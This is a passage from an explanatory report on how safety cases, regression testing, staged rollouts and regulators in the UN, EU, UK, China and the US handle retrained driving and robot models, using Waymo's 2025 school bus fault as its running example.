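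Counting changed decisions is more useful than counting changed weights, but the result depends on which cases the engineers choose. Suppose they run both releases on a million recorded situations, of which 100 involve stopped school buses. If the new release wrongly passes ten of those buses, only 0.001 per cent of outcomes have changed, yet the car now fails at a tenth of stopped school buses. Engineers therefore have to measure the size of a change separately for each claim.

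Many developers also freeze little of the model when they retrain. Physical Intelligence restarted each round of RECAP from its original pre-trained model, and Waymo distils a large model into the smaller one that drives the car. If a developer distils a new small model for each release, that model may have no frozen layers to which the old evidence still applies.

### Tracing the effects of a change

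Change impact analysis traces the links from whatever the developer changed to the claims that depend on it. Wagner and Carlan recommend "live" safety cases, in which software maintains these links, fetches the latest test results and flags the affected claims.

In a modular system, such links could have exposed the August 2025 fault. With a recorded link from the software's predictions about other road users to the claim about waiting, engineers would have known to repeat the school bus tests. But the analysis can only follow recorded links. In an end-to-end model, almost every claim about driving depends on the same weights, so the analysis flags nearly all of these claims.

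Some parts of the school bus case can still survive retraining.

| Part of the case | After the driving model is retrained |
|---|---|
| The brakes can hold the car | Keep, if the vehicle is unchanged |
| A separate guard holds the car when it detects a stop arm | Keep the proof, but check that the model's outputs still suit the guard |
| The model detects the bus and its signals | Test again |
| The model keeps waiting when it blocks traffic | Test again, including with ambulances and city buses |
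| Assistants answer correctly | Keep their accuracy on familiar scenes, but measure again how often the car asks and what it shows them |
| The road record | Count old miles only as far as the developer can defend the belief that the new release is no worse |

Conservative Bayesian inference can quantify the last of these, but it must start from a justified confidence in the update.

A regression suite tests the claims that the analysis has flagged. For the school bus claim, it should include every known failure and also cases where the car should move, such as when a bus has switched off its signals. Without the second kind of case, a model that never drives on after seeing a bus would pass.

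Passing the suite shows only that known failures have not returned under the test conditions. Showing that the system meets the target of one failure in 10,000 encounters would still take about 30,000 tests without a failure, on scenarios outside the training data.

### Staged rollout, indicators and rollback

In a staged rollout, the developer installs a release in a small part of the fleet and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This method can miss rare faults. The faulty school bus software led to about one citation per 1.5 million miles. If 5 per cent of a fleet that drives four million miles a week had run it, those cars would have covered 200,000 miles a week, with a 12 per cent chance of a citation in any one week. The chance of seeing a citation would have reached 95 per cent after about 22 weeks, or two full release cycles. A rollout during the summer holidays would have been even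 less likely to reveal the fault, because few school buses run then.

The main benefit of a small rollout is that it limits how many cars have the fault while the developer investigates the first warning. Waymo's school bus hotfix took eight weeks. In that time, a whole fleet driving four million miles a week would receive about 21 citations at the same citation rate, while 5 per cent of the fleet would receive about one.

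Developers can get earlier warnings from safety performance indicators, which are measurements attached to claims in the safety case. Wagner and Carlan distinguish lagging indicators, which measure harm and violations directly, from leading indicators, which may predict them. For the school bus claim, the number of stopped buses the car passes is a lagging indicator. Leading indicators might include how often the car creeps forward before the stop arm retracts, or how often it asks an assistant about a bus.

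Picardi and colleagues suggest a check that needs no human labels. A pedestrian or an extended stop arm cannot vanish between two video frames, so a detection that vanishes is probably an error. The car could count these disappearances as it drives.

Suppose creeping forward is 50 times as common as a citation, or one event per 30,000 miles. The cars in the 5 per cent rollout would record about seven events a week, so a doubling of the rate would probably show within two or three weeks. But the new release may creep forward more often without passing more buses, or pass buses without creeping first. Wagner and Carlan therefore recommend continually comparing the indicators' predictions with what happens.

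The developer also needs to agree in advance on a threshold for each indicator and a response when it is crossed. If Waymo had required an immediate review whenever one of its cars passed a stopped school bus, it might have recognised the significance of the first event sooner. Wagner and Carlan say violations of the safety case may justify grounding the fleet while engineers find the cause.

Rollback means reinstalling the previous release. It is usually faster than developing a fix, and the old release already has a safety case. According to Waymo, software from before 20 August 2025 did not have the school bus fault, so rollback would probably have removed it.

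The old release also has known faults, including any that the new one corrected. The roads, maps or remote assistance tools may have changed since it was last in service, so its safety case may no longer apply in full. A developer should test the old release under current conditions before a rollback is needed. Until a correction is ready, keeping cars away from school routes at the start and end of the school day may be safer than running either release there.

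### Bias, authorship, confidence and secrecy

A team that writes a safety case for a product it wants to release risks confirmation bias. Engineers can easily find thousands of recordings in which the car waits properly for a school bus, but a careful search for the times it left too early matters much more. Chen and colleagues report that teams sometimes write the argument to document decisions they have already made.

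Assurance 2.0 addresses this with defeaters, which require the team to look for reasons it may be wrong. They help only if someone is motivated to find good ones. A team could list weak objections, refute them all and become more confident. Chen and colleagues include confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the method's remaining problems.

Developers write their own safety cases largely because they know their systems best and have the data, but independent assessors can challenge those cases. *Agile Safety Case Assessments for Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Wagner, 2026) argues that the industry has put far more effort into constructing safety cases than into evaluating them systematically. Wagner's method compares a developer's argument with cases that others have reviewed, then evaluates the quality of the evidence. He has applied it to cases from several developers.

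This is a useful step, but assessors who help a developer improve its case throughout development may become less willing to reject it. One of Wagner's reference cases also comes from the framework he helped create. The final judgement would be more credible if it came from an assessor who had no part in the earlier reviews and whom the developer could not dismiss for an unfavourable answer.

The lack of a number for overall confidence is harder to fix. Suppose a developer is 95 per cent confident in each of the four smaller school bus claims. Its confidence that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81 per cent, if the doubts are independent, 95 per cent if they overlap completely, and 80 per cent if they never overlap. With 150 claims that all have to be true, 99 per cent confidence in each would leave only 22 per cent overall if the doubts were independent, though a reader who sees 150 well-supported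 claims might easily assume that overall confidence is high.

Defenders of qualitative cases are right that exact figures for the competence of a test manager or the completeness of a hazard list would be mostly invented. But safety cases should still include the figures that developers can measure, such as failures per school bus encounter.

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) compare AI-based systems with conventional safety-critical ones in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. They attribute the gaps in assurance for AI-based systems to uncertainty in the safety arguments, and conclude that closing the gaps will require extensions to established methods. They expect these extensions to only partly reduce the gaps, even when combined in a single framework. A well-organised safety case for a learned system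 can therefore still provide less assurance than one for a conventional system.

Outsiders cannot fully judge a safety case when the developer keeps its evidence secret. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as security weaknesses and commercially valuable designs. But Wagner and Carlan write that regulators often receive incomplete and optimistic accounts of risk, and they published the upper levels of their own safety case template because they think safety should not be a competitive advantage. A template lists the questions a developer ought to answer. To judge the answers about how a car handles school buses, for example, outsiders would also need the target failure rate, the number of encounters and held-out tests for the current release, and every failure among them. Publishing those figures would reveal little about how the model works.

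## What regulators require

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum where governments agree common vehicle rules adopted its first rules for fully driverless vehicles. They require a manufacturer to submit a safety case and monitor its vehicles in service. Regulators have the same difficulty as a developer's own assessors, because the developer soon replaces the release they examined. Countries differ most in what they require the developer to do then.

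### The two UN instruments

The forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The two regulations have largely the same technical requirements but come under different treaties and have different legal effects.

The Global Technical Regulation comes under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States and China. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) says that each member should start its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and must give written reasons if it finds it cannot. The text has no force in a country until that country adopts it. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the January 2026 draft, the law firm Sidley Austin predicts that the US will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations, although the text may influence what American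 regulators accept as good evidence.

The UN Regulation comes under a 1958 agreement. Most of the agreement's members use type approval, which means an authority must examine and approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a summary of the UN documents. It is not yet in force, and a formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives members six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or opted out. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News instead expected the rules to take effect in about a month.

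A driverless car approved under the regulation will still need national approval before it can drive on public roads (electrive, *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

Under both instruments, an ADS must be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) calls this a central principle of the draft. Under guidance proposed by the UK and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, each manufacturer would explain how it applies the comparison. The manufacturer could use a model of a reference driver, as Waymo does in its collision tests, or describe how a careful driver behaves. The two approaches can give different results. For example, a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does as well as the reference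 driver in a collision test, even though a careful driver would have stopped.

### What a manufacturer has to show

The manufacturer first needs a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Under the draft that Sidley analysed, independent auditors from both inside and outside the company must check this system periodically. The manufacturer then uses a safety case to argue that a particular automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk within its operational design domain.

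The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Authorities judge whether each test environment is suitable, and can ask for demonstrations or more tests. An amendment proposed shortly before the vote, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make manufacturers document each simulator's coverage and limits.

The authority can also run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs suggests that assessors choose scenarios based on the system's description and the claims in its safety case. They may run these in simulation, and may include conditions at the edge of the operational design domain or outside it, where the car should detect that it cannot continue. The guidance also suggests that assessors judge coverage by considering driving conditions, behaviours, types of scenario and traffic rules together, since none of these is enough alone.

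A proposal from SAE would require a manufacturer to find the root cause of any crash that the automated driving system helps cause during testing, and to show how the final system addresses it. After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use the results to revise its list of hazards. Each vehicle also needs a recorder for safety-related data. The European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance under which a manufacturer would analyse every occurrence but would not have to correct every fault, because a change has consequences of its own. This makes sense for a trained model, since correcting one rare fault can cause another, but the rule also gives a manufacturer an easy reason to leave a fault alone. An authority can judge such a decision only if it sees estimates of the risk of leaving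 the fault and the risk of changing the software.

The first versions of the rules leave out remote assistance, which the working group has listed as a future topic. This omission is serious because a remote assistant's wrong answer led a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin in January 2026.

### When the software changes after approval

An older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, covers software updates in countries that use type approval. It requires manufacturers to check whether an update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the authority, which decides whether to extend the approval.

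Re-approval is usually manageable for conventional software, because engineers can show that an update to the radio does not affect the brakes. But retraining changes weights that influence almost every driving decision, so on a strict reading of the rules, every retrained release would need the authority's approval again. If a developer issued a release every eleven weeks and the authority took three months to review each one, the next release would be ready before the authority had finished reviewing the current one. Urgent corrections would be subject to the same delay.

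A looser reading would let harmful changes through. Waymo could truthfully have described its August 2025 release as a routine improvement to prediction, but by its own account the release made its cars pass stopped school buses.

The UN working group still intends to consider "system updates and thresholds" among other matters of implementation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It also plans at least two rounds of amendments to the regulations, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to a later GlobalAutoRegs summary. A developer releasing an update every eleven weeks would issue about twelve between the vote and that deadline.

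In the meantime, authorities will have to rely heavily on the safety management system. If an authority trusts the manufacturer's procedure for testing releases, it does not have to examine each release in detail. Waymo's safety case works in much the same way, and both approaches have the weakness that a faulty release could pass the procedure.

Authorities could base the threshold for a full review on behaviour instead of the size of the change. For example, an authority could keep a few hundred secret scenarios for each important claim, such as that a car waits for school buses, and require a review whenever a new release fails a scenario that the old release passed. The manufacturer would not need to predict which behaviours its retraining might affect.

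### Authorisation before use

The EU has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The current text dates from 24 March 2026. *EU type approvals for motor vehicles with a fully automated driving function*, from Germany's vehicle authority (KBA), says that KBA can approve Level 4 vehicles for production in small series if the manufacturer already holds a certificate for its safety management system. This predates the 2026 revision, so the restriction to small series may no longer apply in full.

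Europe is less prepared to check later releases than the first one. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes safety assessment of vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational". Periodic inspections were designed to find worn brakes and broken lights, so a car with a dangerous new driving model could pass one. CERTAIN, an EU-funded project, is developing a system to assess vehicles from their operating data instead.

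The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate system of authorisation. A vehicle must pass a statutory self-driving test of whether it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The government must set safety principles intended to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, or to make roads safer overall. Each authorised vehicle has a company responsible for ensuring that it continues to pass the test. This duty therefore covers later releases, but the company may be the first to judge whether a release still passes. In 2025, the government said it aimed to launch the full system in the second half of 2027.

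China has a stricter rule on updates. A 2021 directive from its industry ministry forbids manufacturers to add or update automated driving functions through online software upgrades without approval. This prevents developers from deciding for themselves that a change is harmless, but it could delay corrections. At a UN meeting in January 2026, China's representative said that its national regulation for automated driving builds on the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions.

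### Self-certification in the US and permits in California

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and no federal authority approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA can investigate vehicles for safety defects and seek a recall if it finds one. No federal standard yet specifies how well an ADS must drive, so a developer can install a retrained release without federal approval.

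Most of NHTSA's recent rulemaking concerns the vehicle's equipment rather than how it drives. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) lists proposals to change standards for gear displays, windscreen wipers and brakes to suit vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. These changes would remove obstacles to new designs but would not require a test of whether the software recognises a closed lane.

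A manufacturer whose vehicle does not meet existing standards can apply to NHTSA for an exemption. NHTSA used to attach one fixed set of conditions for the life of the vehicle, but found this impractical for automated driving systems, whose abilities and operating area can change greatly over that time. Since June 2025, it has used a permanent exemption condition that refers to a separate operational authorisation. The first authorisation reflects what the system can currently do, which might be driving slowly in a small area. NHTSA can later replace it with one that allows more, or change the terms if a safety problem appears.

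This is a sensible way to regulate a system that changes, but NHTSA designed it mainly for changes in operations. A retrained model that drives the same streets at the same speeds does not automatically need a new authorisation, although NHTSA could add that requirement to an authorisation's terms. Vehicles that meet the federal standards do not need an exemption, so the authorisations do not apply to them.

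For those vehicles, NHTSA depends on reports and investigations. It changed its crash reporting order in June 2025, and between then and the end of that year it received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving an ADS and 787 involving Level 2 driver assistance. By July 2026, its follow-up with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and seven recalls. The agency says that before it issued the order, it learned of such crashes haphazardly, for example from the news. It still learns that way about dangerous driving that does not end in a crash, including the driving that led to its school bus investigation of Waymo.

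In March 2026, NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to turn into one or more federal standards. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over ADS vehicles. Sidley says the bill also aims to replace state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework, which could limit what states such as California can do.

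California requires developers to hold a permit from its Department of Motor Vehicles. Rules adopted in 2026 let the department restrict part of a company's operations without suspending the whole permit, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November. The restriction applies to every software release, so a developer cannot end it by issuing a new one. The department also decides whether the company has shown enough to have the restriction lifted. In a federal recall, by contrast, the company chooses and installs the remedy, and NHTSA may find out much later that it did not work.

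| System | Before first use | When the developer retrains |
|---|---|---|
| EU type approval | An authority approves the vehicle type | The developer must return to the authority if the change affects the approval |
| UK Act, once fully in operation | The government authorises the vehicle | The responsible company must ensure that it still passes the self-driving test |
| China | The authorities approve the product | Updates to automated driving functions need approval |
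| US federal rules | The manufacturer certifies the vehicle | No approval, but a duty to recall if a safety defect appears |
| California | The state issues a permit | The limits on where and how the cars operate still apply |

None of the regulatory systems in the table guarantees that someone outside the company will examine a retrained model's driving before it reaches the road. China's comes closest, but the value of an approval there depends on what the authority tests.

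### Machinery law and robot standards

Robots come under machinery law instead of vehicle law. The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Where a system with such behaviour controls a machine, the machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. The machine must also record data about safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer has to keep for a year, and someone must be able to correct the machine at any time.

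Two of these terms fit general-purpose robots poorly. "Self-evolving" most naturally describes a system that learns while it works, but a robot running a fixed release changes only when the developer installs a new one. If authorities read the term narrowly, a model retrained every few weeks could fall outside the requirement. The "defined task" is also hard to state for a robot whose owner can ask it to fold shirts or cook.

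The regulation requires independent assessment only for learned components that perform a safety function. A developer can therefore avoid the assessment by using a conventional guard for safety, such as a scanner that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close. This is a good incentive when the danger is that the arm will hit someone. But the regulation's category of safety components may not cover a model that causes harm in other ways, such as by leaving a stove on.

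The regulation also covers changes made after sale. A physical or digital change that the manufacturer did not plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change generally takes on the manufacturer's duties. A developer's own planned retraining would not count as a substantial modification, even if it introduced a regression, but a warehouse company's fine-tuning of a general model for its own robots could.

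The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other covers its installation in a workplace. The new edition includes most of the guidance on sharing a workspace with people that ISO had published separately as ISO/TS 15066. Its protective distances and force limits remain useful after retraining, but meeting them is little evidence that a general model will choose a safe task.

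Humanoids pose a further problem because cutting their power can make them fall. In 2025, ISO was developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Until such a standard is in use, a developer has to justify its own definition of a safe stop.

### Process rules or a pass mark

Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March 2026 that the new rules rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). This approach suits a single set of rules that has to cover both a lorry on a motorway and a robotaxi in a city centre. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says the framework is designed for that range.

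A fixed test loses its value once developers train on it. No single software release is driven far enough for a regulator to check its death rate, which is the number the public cares about most.

Because of this flexibility, two authorities can look at the same evidence and disagree. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. One of its general requirements is that the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause a collision". No evidence could establish this for every future drive, so in practice the authority has to decide how much doubt to accept. Under SAE's proposed guidance on monitoring, a performance problem counts as an unreasonable risk only after analysis of its frequency and severity, but the guidance gives no figure for either. Suppose one country accepts one school bus violation in every 1,000 encounters and another accepts one in every 10,000.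 If the two recognise each other's approvals, a developer could seek approval from the more lenient country.

The draft guidance leaves sample sizes to manufacturers too. For tests of how an ADS hands over control or stops when it cannot continue, a Commission proposal removed references to statistical methods and asks the manufacturer to justify its number of scenarios. An assessor might accept twenty tests without a failure, which would not rule out a failure rate as high as 14 per cent. The guidance could require manufacturers to state the failure rate that their tests rule out, without setting a single pass mark for every system.

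Process rules also depend heavily on the people who apply them. An auditor has to judge whether a simulator is credible, whether the list of hazards is complete and whether test cases have entered the training data. Few authorities have much experience making these judgments about large trained models. The European Transport Safety Council objected to draft rules under which an authority might check compliance with another country's traffic laws only by audit, and wants tests on that country's roads. It is right, because an audit can confirm that a company considered French road signs without showing that the car obeys them.

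Public access to the evidence is also limited. Under the UN rules, manufacturers submit their safety cases and monitoring reports to authorities, but the published summaries of the rules don't mention a general duty to make them public. The US asks for less evidence before deployment but publishes more afterwards. NHTSA posts crash and recall reports online, although companies can withhold some crash details. A country that adopts the UN approach could also publish the monitoring reports for each release.

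The US may also be the first large market to rely on specified tests instead of a safety case. Federal law requires safety standards to be practicable and objective, so NHTSA cannot simply adopt the UN's requirement of a persuasive safety case as its performance standard, and will probably have to specify tests. NHTSA also says the test procedures must let manufacturers make sure their vehicles comply. This makes it difficult to use secret scenarios, which are the best protection against training to the test.

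NHTSA could partly avoid this by publishing the range for each parameter of a scenario and choosing the values on the day of the test. A manufacturer would know that a pedestrian will step out from behind a van at between 0.5 and 3 metres per second, but not the exact speed or distance. To be confident of passing, it would have to make each release safe across the whole range.
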